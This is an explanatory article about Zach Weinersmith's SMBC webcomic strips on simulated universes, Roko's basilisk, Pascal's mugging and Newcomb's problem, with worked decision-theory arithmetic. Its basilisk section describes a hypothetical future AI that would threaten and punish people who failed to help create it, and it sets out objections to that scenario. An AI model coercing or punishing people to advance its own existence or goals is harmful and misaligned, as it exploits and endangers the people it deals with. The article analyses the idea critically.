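# Zach Weinersmith's SMBC comics on Roko's basilisk, simulation arguments and acausal reasoning

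## The comic and the ideas it draws on

*Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC) is a webcomic that the American cartoonist Zach Weinersmith has produced since 2002. It appears daily and is usually about science, philosophy, religion, economics and sex. Some of its jokes about philosophy and artificial intelligence touch on a few related thought experiments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument concerns whether we live in a computer simulation. Roko's basilisk is a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. Pascal's mugging is a demand backed by a tiny probability of a vast outcome, and Newcomb's problem is a choice that someone else has already predicted. Much of the debate about these puzzles has taken place on the internet forum LessWrong.

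Weinersmith began the comic in college, as a three-panel strip about the romances and studies of a few students. That version ran from January to September 2002, when he dropped the students for single-panel gags. Longer strips later returned alongside them. SMBC has had almost no regular cast or continuing story since, so each strip has to set up its own premise. Around 2005 he moved to daily updates, and by 2007 he was living off the comic. In between, he went back to university to study physics, partly to find material, and left with "almost half of a physics degree", in the words of Symmetry's *Jokes for nerds*. He dates the comic's geekier turn to that time.

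AI was a stock subject of the comic long before chatbots became common. SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach* lists threatening AIs, computers and robots among its constant themes, along with aliens, superheroes and the biblical God, and notes that many strips take a whimsical idea to extremes. According to the entry, conversations with AIs, aliens or God tend to bring the human characters unwelcome news about their place in the universe. An AI may therefore appear in an SMBC strip because the joke needs a character who knows more than the humans, a role a god could also fill.

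SMBC has no editor, so Weinersmith decides how closely a strip follows the philosophical argument it draws on. He told Walt Hickey, in *Numlock Best of 2018* (2018), that his wife and a colleague read the jokes in advance and say whether each one is good, bad or nearly there. He called the comic "the most personal thing I do".

### Panels, hovertext and bonus panel

A complete strip has up to three parts: the main panels, the hovertext and a bonus panel. The hovertext is an extra line, often a second joke, that appears when the cursor rests on the strip. The bonus panel opens when the reader clicks a red button underneath. Fans call it the "votey" because, according to the fan-run SMBC Wiki, it began in November 2006 as a reward for readers who voted for SMBC in an online ranking of webcomics. At first voters got a rejected idea or an early sketch. Soon Weinersmith was promising them a look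 at what happened after the day's comic, and in June 2008 he put the panel behind the red button for everyone.

The three parts can make different points. "How AI Reporting Works", a strip of 9 October 2021, is a good example because a full transcript is available. The linguist Mark Liberman (2021) reposted the strip on the blog Language Log, in *How AI Reporting Works*, and a commenter there transcribed all of it for people who use screen readers. A man tells a computer that has scanned all of human literature to make a novel statement about life. It produces gibberish for eight panels. In the ninth it produces "People like pie", and the man leaps up in amazement. The last panel is a newspaper front page with a headline about machine intelligence comprehending human desires and a prediction from the machine's inventor that it will change everything.

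Up to this point, the strip mocks the press and the inventor who feeds it. In the hovertext, Weinersmith then notes that the gibberish is down to four panels, a grudging admission that the technology has improved. In the bonus panel, the computer gloats that "the fools" have not noticed how many of its coherent phrases come verbatim from its training data, which turns a babbling machine into a schemer. This claim about memorisation is the strip's only technical allegation, and it is absent from the main panels, so someone who read only those would describe a joke about journalists.

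Hovertext written in the first person is weak evidence of what Weinersmith thinks, because it is not always clear who is speaking. In the hovertext of a May 2026 strip, reproduced in Liberman's *PhD-level intelligence?* (2026), the speaker is plainly Weinersmith, who suspects that people in the field have been making the same joke, word for word, for 20 years. The hovertext of Weinersmith's *Wants* (2026) also uses the first person, but its speaker is addressing a robot overlord and denying a fetish for robot overlords.

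Hovertext arrived only in the mid-2010s, and when the site changed its layout in March 2015, the text at first just repeated the strip's title, according to SMBC Wiki's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* page. An older strip without hovertext is therefore still complete. According to the wiki, Weinersmith drew hundreds of new bonus panels in 2015 and 2016 for his strips from 2002 to 2008, often to make fun of the old work, so a bonus panel can be more than ten years newer than its strip. The wiki's editors add that in recent years the site has often attached a bonus panel to the wrong strip or left it out, so a panel that seems unrelated to its strip may really be unrelated.

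### Finding and identifying a strip

The archive held over 3,000 strips by October 2015, according to AIPT's *Science Cartoonist Series* (2015). At one strip a day since then, the total has passed 7,000.

The official archive is the authoritative source because it holds the drawings. Until 4 March 2015 the site identified strips by date, and since then it has used titles. Titles recur, so a title with a date is a much safer reference than a title alone. For example, the addresses of *Wants* and of Weinersmith's *Prompt* (2026), published two days before *Wants*, both end in "-2", which marks a title the site had already used. Text search works poorly in the archive because the dialogue is part of the image.

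According to its *Main Page*, the fan-run SMBC Wiki has a page for every strip, but almost all of these pages still lack a proper transcript and an explanation. For now, a bot has extracted text from the images with Amazon's text-recognition software. The *Main Page* warns that the results have "a lot of errors" and recommends them only for finding a comic by its words.

Missing speaker names are a bigger problem in these transcripts than misread letters. The transcript of one strip about machine intelligence gives only the lines, without speakers, panel breaks or a description of the drawing. Someone doubts that AI will ever show anything "emergent" beyond humans. Someone asks the other to imagine a being with Shakespeare's poetic power, Newton's clarity and Gödel's logic, in conversation with its equals and free of hunger, anger, fear and lust. Someone has stopped listening because there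 were too many words. Then someone says, "The only reason we don't kill all of you is pity." Most readers will guess correctly which lines are the robot's, helped by the hovertext, in which a man pushes the robot into the sea. But in a strip about a threat or a wager, a wrong guess about the speaker would reverse the argument.

Readers' posts are the other source of descriptions. The one on Language Log is better evidence than any bot transcript, because a person recorded who speaks and what the picture shows. But someone writing a post may not have seen the whole strip. The comic's news feed, for instance, prints the hovertext as an ordinary line but only links to the bonus panel, so a subscriber can read and discuss a strip without opening that panel.

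### LessWrong, expected value and two ways of choosing

LessWrong is the main meeting place of a community that calls itself rationalist. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writes about artificial intelligence and decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* mentions both subjects in introducing him, though the interviewer finds his beliefs about machines preposterous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was far warmer about the community in *Book Review*, where he praised Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the first book-length study of it. Yudkowsky's two interests are closely related because anyone who builds a powerful AI has to decide how it will make choices. Other agents can also copy a program or read its code in advance, which they cannot do with a person,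 so puzzles about perfect predictors have more practical relevance for AI.

Most of these puzzles rely on expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a raffle ticket costs $1 and gives a 1% chance of $150, its expected value is 0.01 × $150 + 0.99 × $0 = $1.50. That is 50 cents more than the price, so judged by expected value, the ticket is worth buying. A ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1.5 million has the same expected value. Pascal's mugging relies on the fact that a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero.

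The rule also doesn't specify whether to use probabilities based on what an act would *cause* or on what it would *indicate*. The two usually give the same answer, but philosophers have a stock example in which they differ. In it, smoking is harmless, but a certain gene gives people both a taste for smoking and a fatal disease. Everyone with the gene gets the disease, and nobody else does. The gene is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. The pleasure of smoking has a value of 10, and the disease has a value of −100.

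Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that one performs the act. Smoking then scores 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 and abstaining scores −0.2 × 100 = −20, so abstaining seems to be the better choice. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The smoker either already has the gene or does not, and smoking does not change the probability *p* that they have it. Smoking scores 10 − 100*p* and abstaining scores −100*p*, so smoking is better by 10 whatever *p* is. Most people side with the causal theory here, since abstaining would avoid the bad news without preventing the disease. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that a person who notices a craving already has the bad news, and that smoking adds nothing to it.

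In the other kind of case, evidential reasoning does better than causal reasoning. Two copies of one program are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each can keep $10 or give it up, in which case the other copy receives $100. Causal reasoning favors keeping the money, because doing so leaves a copy $10 better off whatever the other copy does. But identical programs with identical inputs produce identical outputs, so a copy that gives up its $10 can infer that the other is doing the same. Two copies that reason evidentially therefore leave with $100 each, compared with $10 each if they reason causally.

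This second pair reasons acausally, meaning that each copy chooses based on what its choice implies about an agent it cannot physically affect. Causal theorists answer that the set-up merely rewards a certain type of chooser, and that neither copy could have made itself richer by acting differently in its own room. Their opponents point to the missing $90. A predictor replaces the second copy in Newcomb's problem, and a machine that does not exist yet replaces it in Roko's basilisk.

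### What Weinersmith has said himself

What a character says in SMBC is a poor guide to Weinersmith's own opinions, and he has a record of enjoying arguments he thinks are wrong. In 2013 he started BAHFest, a comedy festival that he described to Hickey as a game of giving "the best justification for an entirely wrong theory of science". Making a good case for something absurd in a strip is a similar exercise.

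Weinersmith's longest recent conversation on related subjects is a 2024 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good and that takes risks to human survival seriously. They talked for about three hours, mostly about *A City on Mars*, the sceptical book on space settlement that he wrote with his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith. He handled small probabilities with some care. He said that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives once in 50 to 100 million years, or between one chance in a million and one in 500,000 for a given century. The technology to push asteroids away would also let someone push one towards Earth. He thought it hard to say which danger is larger, and far from obvious that humanity should develop this power and make it available to everyone. He considers how a remedy would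 change the odds of a catastrophe as well as how bad the catastrophe would be.

Weinersmith said he was excited about AI but had no "prediction capacity" for what even five years would bring. He suspected that governments would write rules only after a robot had started killing people, but he also saw a danger in regulating before anyone knows what needs regulating. As an artist, he found it "a little creepy" to watch AI encroach on his career, and he consoled himself that he might have more time for his rose garden. When Rodriguez raised the idea of sending digital minds into space, Weinersmith had not thought about it much and did not know whether more minds would be better.

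Weinersmith came closest to discussing simulated worlds in an aside about economics. Rodriguez had suggested that a future economy might run short of physical resources. Weinersmith replied that if everyone's brain went into virtual reality, and value depends on how people feel, one could fit unlimited value into their lives. He called this weird and "kind of sad". The aside concerns what people might do with simulations, not whether we are in one. Neither he nor Rodriguez mentioned the simulation argument, Roko's basilisk, Pascal's mugging or Newcomb's problem.

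## Simulated universes in SMBC

Weinersmith had drawn the subject twelve years before that interview. In an SMBC strip of 29 February 2012, number 2535 in the archive, someone asks whether we are in a simulated reality and gets a calculation in reply. The strip counts levels of simulations inside simulations, whereas Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published nine years earlier, counts people. The two counts support different conclusions, though a reader who knows Bostrom's argument may take the strip for a version of it.

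### Bostrom's argument

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) sums up his 2003 paper as the claim that at least one of three things is true: (1) humans will very probably die out before they reach a "posthuman" stage, with vastly more computing power than today; (2) civilisations that reach this stage almost never run many simulations of their own past; or (3) we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

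If a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage, and each of those runs *N* simulations of a history like its own, with as many people in each as in the real one, there are *fN* simulated people for every real one. The simulated share of all such people is then *fN* / (*fN* + 1). If one civilisation in a thousand reaches that stage and runs a million simulations, *fN* is 1,000 and the share is 99.9%. The share is small only if hardly any civilisations reach the stage or those that do run hardly any simulations. Anyone who rejects both possibilities has to accept that almost everyone with a life like ours is simulated.

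Bostrom applies the share of people who are simulated to our own case through what he calls the bland indifference principle. If we cannot tell from our experience whether we are simulated, our confidence that we are should match that share. The principle covers only people who could not tell their situations apart, so simulated dinosaurs, however many, would have no bearing on us.

Some critics reply that we might live before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom grants this but points out that if everyone with experiences like ours made that guess, nearly all of them would be wrong. Others object that simulated people could not trust the physics behind his estimates of future computing power. He answers that if we are in a simulation, one of his three options is already true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument still holds.

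The simulation hypothesis is only the last of the three options, and a person can accept the argument while rejecting the hypothesis. Bostrom does roughly that. He thinks the argument is basically sound and gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability". He usually declines to name a figure, although *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a 2005 paper of his for a figure of about 20%. People often tell him that one of the options is obviously true, but they disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

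### The strip of 29 February 2012

A bot transcript of strip 2535 on SMBC Wiki doesn't identify the speakers and scrambles the longest line, but the order of the argument is still clear. Someone replies to the opening question by saying that the real question is whether we can simulate reality here. If we can, the argument goes, ours is not the least complicated reality. If our simulation can contain another one, we are at least two levels from the bottom.

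The scrambled line, once put back in order, then gives a calculation. It assumes that each simulation is at most a thousandth the size of the universe it is in, and that the smallest possible one is one Planck volume from the perspective of our universe. It concludes that we are "61st from the bottom!"

Next, someone asks whether there are any simulations above us. Another character answers that we would just have to find signs that our universe is "optimized for good computation", such as a minimum temperature, a maximum speed, or a rule that position and momentum are knowable only to certain tolerances. Our universe has all three, in absolute zero, the speed of light and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The strip doesn't name them, but a character recognises them and exclaims, "Oh my god! I'm just a program!", then adds that they are not even a good one. The other offers a correction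 that at first sounds comforting, that the universe is the program, but then says, "You're just a subroutine", meaning a small piece of code that a larger program runs when it needs it. In the bonus panel someone announces, "I'm gonna delete myself!" The hovertext is only the date, because the strip is from before Weinersmith began writing hovertext.

The punchline depends on the second half of the argument. With the 61 levels, the characters are near the top of a tall stack, which is flattering, but the speculation about physics then reduces them to part of someone else's software.

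### Checking the 61 levels

The strip's arithmetic is right. A Planck volume is a cube with sides of one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which present theories of space stop being reliable. That gives a volume of about 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ cubic metres. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light years and a volume of about 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so it contains about 8.5 × 10¹⁸⁴, or roughly 10¹⁸⁵, Planck volumes. Each level down divides the available space by 1,000, which reduces the exponent by three. Since 185 / 3 is about 61.7, there is room for 61 whole steps.

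The number of levels also depends little on the size of the universe. A common mistake is to take the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, as its radius in light years. That makes the volume less than a thirtieth of what it should be, but the result is still 61. The size ratio between levels, which the strip assumes, matters far more. If each simulation could be a tenth the size of its host, 184 levels would fit. At a millionth, 30 would fit, and at a billionth, 20.

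"Size" must mean the space the computer takes up in our universe, since a simulated world can look any size from the inside. A single Planck volume is therefore an extremely generous minimum, because by the 61st level a computer simulating a universe would have to fit in fewer than a hundred Planck volumes. A more realistic minimum might be one litre, the volume of the "ultimate laptop" that the physicist Seth Lloyd used to work out the physical limits of computing. With that minimum, the same calculation gives 27 levels.

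So 61 is the most that could fit under the strip's assumptions, but the character who announces it treats that maximum as a statement of where we are. The earlier line, that we are "at least two" from the bottom, gives a minimum, which holds if somebody builds those two simulations. If nobody ever builds a simulation, we are at the bottom, however many Planck volumes there are.

The sum also gives no information about the levels above ours, because it uses only the size of our own universe and our own smallest length. It would come out the same if ours were the original universe or if a million others lay above it. The strip's characters correctly treat the levels above as a separate question.

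Bostrom expects a very different stack. Simulations that run their own simulations would need more and more computing power from whoever runs the outermost one. He suggests that simulators would either stop simulated civilisations from using too much of it or end them soon after they started to. Unless the original universe allows infinite computation, he thinks most civilisations might then be "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run genuine simulations themselves.

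The physicist Sean Carroll sees a problem for this argument in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (Preposterous Universe, 2016), where he takes up a point that a young audience member had raised in a discussion. A simulated civilisation has less computing power than its simulators, so resolution falls from level to level until nobody at the bottom level can simulate a realistic civilisation. If most simulated people live at or near that level, people who think they are typical should expect never to build such simulations. Yet the usual reason for taking the hypothesis seriously is that civilisations like ours probably will build them. I think this is a strong objection to a careless version of the argument, which projects our own future and then concludes that we are simulated. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's version, which requires only that some civilisation has enough power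 to run many simulations, and which already allows for the possibility that our own evidence about computing is misleading.

Another physicist, Marcelo Gleiser, objects in *Why Reality Is Not a Video Game* that nothing limits the chain to one set of advanced simulators, who might have simulators of their own. In the strip, the Planck volume sets a lowest level of simulation, but there is no highest level. This is uncomfortable but hardly a contradiction, because Bostrom's argument concerns the share of people who are simulated, which can be high with one level above us or with many.

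### Signs of economical computing

The strip's test for levels above ours is whether our physics would take little computing power to simulate. The three signs count as evidence only if they are more likely in a simulated universe than in an unsimulated one, and they do not all meet that condition equally well.

The speed limit is the best of these signs. If no influence travels faster than light, a computer can update one region of space using only what is happening nearby, and can divide the work among many processors. A minimum temperature is a poor sign, because temperature reflects how much energy a system's parts have available to exchange, and any system with a lowest energy state has a point below which it cannot cool. Quantum uncertainty looks like rounding, as if the machine stored position and momentum to a limited number of decimal places. But quantum physics as a whole is hard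 to simulate on an ordinary computer. An exact description of 300 particles with two possible states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of particles in the observable universe. Someone trying to limit the computation would be unlikely to choose quantum physics unless they had a quantum computer. Bostrom makes this point about quantum computers in reply to news stories that took the difficulty of simulating certain quantum systems as proof that we are not in a simulation.

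He also doubts that simulators would compute the physics at all. They would need only enough detail to convince the people inside, and could fill in distant or tiny things when somebody looked. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* compares this to a video game that draws only the visible part of a scene. Such a simulation saves computation by leaving things out, whatever the laws of physics are, so looking for laws that save computation, as the strip does, would be a mistake.

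Bostrom discusses a better-designed test that Beane and colleagues proposed in 2014. If a simulation used a regular grid for space, the most energetic cosmic rays might show a preference for certain directions. Unlike the strip's signs, this is a specific prediction about something not already built into the theory. Bostrom still expects little from the test, because he thinks a grid covering the whole universe would be absurdly wasteful, and human physicists already have grid techniques that remove such traces.

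Bostrom thinks the relevant evidence is mostly about civilisations. If ours came close to technological maturity with no great danger in sight, early extinction would look less likely, and his other two options would both look more likely. The strip's opening remark, that the real question is whether we can simulate reality here, therefore has some importance. The character uses it only to count the levels below ours, but success in building such simulations would also bear on whether there is a level above.

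In *Simulation Inferences*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen tries to infer something about the simulators' computer. Branwen starts from the premise that a simulator must contain more information than its simulation, so a universe that takes *n* units to describe needs a host with at least *n* + 1. In the worst case, the simulators track all of the roughly 10⁸⁶ particles in the observable universe, which takes 10⁹² bytes at a megabyte per particle.

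Branwen then allows the simulators to take shortcuts, which greatly reduces the requirement. They can leave out whatever could never affect humanity, delay calculations until someone needs the result, and store repeated patterns instead of recalculating them. They might simulate only the Earth, or one brain, or one mind. At about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a single mind would use a tiny fraction of the capacity of Lloyd's one-litre laptop. Branwen can conclude only that the simulating universe is at least moderately bigger than one Planck volume, which is where the strip's stack of simulations ends. Even this assumes that the simulators' physics resembles ours. The strip needs the same assumption, because how much computation a set of laws takes depends on the kind of computer running them.

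### The "SMBC refutation" and the MetaFilter thread

otto42 (2017), in *The probability we are living in simulation is between 0% and 99.999%*, a post on the community weblog MetaFilter, set the physicist Lisa Randall, who leans towards zero, against Elon Musk, who leans towards the top of the range. The post is dated 11 March 2017 and drew 206 comments. Nineteen minutes after it went up, a member called kyrademon wrote, "I actually think the SMBC refutation is a pretty good one." The comment received 44 favorites, MetaFilter's mark of approval, and the next person to mention it was off to dig through the SMBC archives.

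The strip can't be identified because the comment gives no title, date or summary. It is probably not the 2012 strip, which refutes nothing and ends with a character who is all too convinced. It is also unclear what kyrademon thought the strip had refuted. In the thread, otto42 quoted Musk's reasoning that games are becoming indistinguishable from reality and billions of devices will run them, so the odds that ours is the base reality are one in billions. This reasoning omits the first two of Bostrom's three possibilities. selfnoise replied that humanity was far likelier to die out within 10,000 years than to perfect such technology. That is a fair answer to Musk, but it agrees with Bostrom, since early extinction is one of his possibilities. Pope Guilty disliked Musk's way of counting imagined copies and compared it to the reasoning behind Roko's basilisk.

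SMBC probably has several more strips on the subject. In a discussion of Boing Boing's *Elon Musk thinks we're probably living in a simulation*, a commenter said that SMBC "talks about this a fair amount" and introduced a favourite strip only as "this one". The commenter felt that it captured all there is to the simulation argument, which suggests that this strip is sceptical too. It is unclear whether it is the one kyrademon had in mind.

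Several people on MetaFilter reinvented the jokes of the 2012 strip without mentioning it. One supposed that the speed of light would go up when the simulators installed more memory. Another, ryanrs, found it suspicious that the speed of light is high enough to ignore in daily life but too low to let us travel anywhere interesting. Someone else proposed handing out billions of powerful microscopes and telescopes to overload the machine, much as Branwen considers sending probes to the far corners of the universe. A member called You Can't Tip a Buick gave the best reply to all of this, which was that what is hard to compute in our universe need not be hard in the one that hosts it.

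The thread's most technical dispute was about the strip's other assumption, that a simulation has to be smaller than its host. ryanrs had said that nested simulations must be far less complex than their parents. sexyrobot disagreed, arguing that if it takes one atom to simulate one atom, a computer running at a tenth of the speed could use a tenth of the atoms, and the people inside would never notice the delay. ryanrs answered that this works for processing but not for memory, because a slow computer can process one part of a universe at a time but still has to store the state of all the other parts.

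jaduncan then brought up compression. An audio file can shrink without losing any information, and a short formula can generate an enormous landscape. To ryanrs, a universe that comes out of a short formula is a small universe, however far it seems to stretch. emmalemma added that no lossless method can shorten every possible file. A small machine can therefore hold a large universe if that universe is regular enough, but it cannot hold just any universe of that size. The two sides were partly arguing about whether "larger" refers to extent or to information.

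Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, argues that such questions call for a formal link between physics and the theory of computation. He uses the physical Church–Turing thesis to make that link, which is roughly the idea that a computer program can reproduce whatever a physical system does. Running the simulation more slowly would not make the lowest of the strip's 61 levels possible, because a computer of fewer than a hundred Planck volumes has no room to store the state of a universe.

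## Punishing AIs, tiny probabilities and predictors

In many retellings of Roko's basilisk, a future AI simulates people who failed to help create it and punishes the copies. The underlying argument is more about prediction than copying, and prediction is also the subject of Newcomb's problem. When others doubted that the AI would ever exist, Roko argued from a tiny probability and enormous stakes, as in Pascal's mugging.

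### Roko's basilisk

A LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010. It was aimed at Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for a powerful AI that would follow human values while leaving room for moral progress. Roko thought that even an AI with this goal might do something terrible. The accounts by LessWrong and by the sceptics' encyclopedia RationalWiki, in *Roko's basilisk*, suggest four main premises:

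1. The AI wants to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, so if it could have saved them, each day of delay is a great loss.
2. It can model the people who foresaw it, well enough to tell how they would have responded to a threat.
3. It gains from a policy of punishing those who foresaw it and did too little, because fear of punishment makes people give more and so brings its creation forward.
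4. Those people can anticipate the policy, although the AI does not exist yet and cannot announce it.

A threat cannot influence someone who has never thought of it, so the AI has a reason to punish only people who have. Roko's basilisk is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because learning of the argument supposedly puts a person in danger. Roko had in mind donors who knew about threats to human survival but gave less than all their disposable income. He admitted that punishing them would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

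Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. According to LessWrong, RationalWiki's editors at first thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's project. Roko also offered worried donors a cheap way out: buy a lottery ticket and commit to donating any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

The most obvious objection is that the AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. Suppose a person's help is worth 100 to the AI, and the AI loses 1 by punishing someone. If a policy of punishing people who don't help raises the chance of help from 10% to 30%, the AI gains 20 on average and loses 0.7, because it must still punish in the other 70% of cases, so the policy is worth adopting in advance. But once the AI exists, the person has either helped or not, and the AI would lose 1 by punishing them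 and change nothing. An AI that reasons causally would therefore punish no one, and anyone who understood it would know that.

Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a 2014 comment on Reddit but did not think it settled the matter. An AI that reasons acausally, like the two copies that each gave up $10, might carry out the threat because its policy and the person's prediction of that policy are linked. He had proposed a theory of such reasoning, timeless decision theory.

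A second objection works even against an acausal AI. If a person ignores blackmail, the chance of help stays at 10% with or without the threat, so the policy gains nothing and leaves the AI 0.9 worse off. An AI that can predict this has no reason to threaten that person. RationalWiki's article adds that an AI unable to predict the refusal doesn't model the person well enough to blackmail or punish them. That slightly overstates the case, since a model could be accurate in most respects and still miss that the person is stubborn.

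Ignoring blackmail also protects only people who really would ignore it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post, describes an apparent consensus on the forum that such extortion fails against humans, but finds the reasons for it inconclusive. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, 8.8% of respondents said the basilisk had made them anxious, and another 11.8% said it had but that they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent the whole community.

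Yudkowsky's strongest point is that people can't rule out a bluff. The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it then didn't carry it out. To be sure it wasn't bluffing, a person would need to know in detail how it makes decisions, and Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough, himself included. A frightened reader is imagining an AI rather than predicting one, and can just as easily imagine another that punishes people for helping the first.

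The version with copies needs a further premise, because punishing a copy deters only people who care about the copy as they care about themselves or who suspect they may already be the copy. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had raised this second possibility on LessWrong in February 2010, but Roko did not use it. The possibility of being simulated also gives the AI a reason not to punish people, since a more powerful AI may be simulating it to see how it treats them.

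Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments within hours and banned the topic. He wrote that he wanted to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving any future AI a motive for blackmail. Many readers inferred that he believed the argument. He later said he had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they thought would get readers tortured, and he called the deletion "a huge mistake". The ban drew attention to the basilisk, and the deletion had removed the refutations in the comments, so worried readers began writing to RationalWiki's editors for help. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

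### Basilisk jokes and overlord jokes

Jokes about pleasing robot overlords are much older than Roko's post, so a strip in which humans grovel to a machine is not necessarily about the basilisk. A basilisk joke should meet three conditions: the AI punishes people for failing to help create it, it singles out those who foresaw it, and the threat of punishment is meant to influence them before the AI exists. In an ordinary overlord joke, the machine is already in charge, and people obey it, flatter it or suffer under it.

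RationalWiki's article describes a scene from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that comes close to meeting all three. A programmer decides to work on an AI because he expects future digital overlords to punish those who did not help them to power. He foresees the AI and changes his behaviour because of it, and only the special danger to people who foresaw it is left unstated. The webcomic xkcd mentions the basilisk by name in the title text of a 2014 strip, according to explain xkcd's *1450*.

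SMBC probably has a basilisk strip too, since RationalWiki's *SMBC* article lists "SMBC on Roko's basilisk" among its highlights. A March 2021 copy of the article includes that description but not the link, so the strip's title, date and content are unknown. An editor might also have used the basilisk's name loosely for a joke about any vengeful AI. RationalWiki's article on the basilisk lists two webcomics that use the idea, xkcd and *Questionable Content*, but not SMBC.

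Weinersmith's *Wants*, published on 4 August 2026, is too recent to be the strip on that list. Its hovertext twists "I, for one, welcome our new insect overlords", a line from *The Simpsons* that became a stock joke about surrender. The speaker addresses an overlord that is apparently already in power and denies having a fetish, which has nothing to do with who helped build the overlord. The hovertext alone is an ordinary overlord joke, though the panels might be about something else.

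SMBC Wiki's *Control*, from June 2024, is easier to classify because a bot transcript preserves its words. AI theorists worry that a simpler system may be unable to control a smarter one. Meanwhile, the part of someone's brain that cares only about food and sex orders the cerebral cortex to stop doing maths, and the cortex replies, "Yes Master". The hovertext suggests convincing AI that it has committed an original sin, to make it feel guilty. In the bonus panel, another of Weinersmith's suggestions, that machines would be safer with overwhelming desires and no self-control, has doomed humanity. Most surveyed galaxies consider this the funniest part of Earth's history. The strip is about controlling AI, and no machine in it punishes anyone for the past. The hovertext almost reverses the basilisk, because it has humans making the machine feel guilty.

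Another strip puzzled a reader of the blog Comics I Don't Understand. In the discussion (CIDU, 2021), one commenter thought it showed humans as toys of robot overlords. Another saw a reversal of people "bricking" a computer, or making it permanently useless. Neither reading involves a punishment for failing to help, so judging by their descriptions, this is also an overlord joke.

No SMBC strip about Pascal's mugging or Newcomb's problem has turned up, nor has any that is certainly about the basilisk. This is weak evidence that none exists, because few strips have proper transcripts.

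### Pascal's mugging

When someone on LessWrong thought even a one-in-a-billion probability was too high for Roko's AI, Roko replied that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ lives, which would outweigh almost anything. Yudkowsky had already described the problem with this kind of calculation in *Pascal's Mugging*, where a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a vast number of people unless he is given five dollars.

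Suppose the stranger threatens to kill 10³⁰ people and the chance of the threat being real is 10⁻²⁰. Refusing to pay five dollars then leads to 10¹⁰ deaths on average, more than the present population of the Earth. If the listener lowers the probability to 10⁻⁴⁰, the stranger can raise the number of victims to 10⁵⁰ and the average stays the same.

Yudkowsky argues that under Solomonoff induction, a common formal version of Occam's razor, probabilities don't shrink fast enough to offset bigger threats. This method roughly halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, but a short program can describe an enormous number. Yudkowsky's mugger uses a number written with four arrows. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With one more arrow, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. If that extra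 arrow took ten bits to describe, it would divide the probability by about 1,000 but raise the number of victims from a few trillion to a figure too long to write out with all the atoms in the known universe.

A person would laugh and walk on. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the rule exactly would have no reason to dismiss a tiny chance of this kind, which could then override everything else in its calculations.

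One answer Yudkowsky considered is to make hypotheses less probable the more computation they require. If probability falls in proportion to the number of people the mugger has to simulate, a threat against *N* people might have a probability of, say, 10⁻²⁰ / *N*. The expected number of deaths is then 10⁻²⁰ however large *N* is, so nobody needs to pay the mugger five dollars. Yudkowsky called this "a hack that solves the problem" and doubted that it was true. The same rule would favour a universe in which the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

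Commenters on the post argued more simply that paying might be as likely to kill the people as refusing, so the two chances cancel out. Someone replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. With numbers this large, even a tiny imbalance brings the problem back. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who gives in to such threats can be controlled by whoever names the biggest number.

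That last reply sounds like the case for ignoring the basilisk, but the two threats differ. The mugger is present, states the demand and can respond to the payment, so the difficulty comes entirely from the size of the numbers and no acausal reasoning is needed. The basilisk makes no demand, and its victims have to infer one from what they think a future machine would do. Its argument would be just as puzzling with a probability of one half and a modest punishment, so treating large threats as less probable does not solve the acausal part. Ignoring blackmail does not fully solve the mugging either, because there is still a tiny chance that the mugger will kill the people if refused, and with enough lives at stake that chance is enough for the calculation to favor paying.

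Both differ from the wager of the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that an infinite reward in heaven justifies religious devotion even if God's existence is uncertain. The usual objection is that a different god might reward the opposite behaviour, for example by admitting only atheists to heaven. By 2020 Roko was comparing the basilisk to the wager and saying that the same objection defeats it. A comic about heaven and hell would be a joke about the wager, whereas a joke about Pascal's mugging needs a finite stake that somebody can keep raising.

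### Newcomb's problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, which MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* traces to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

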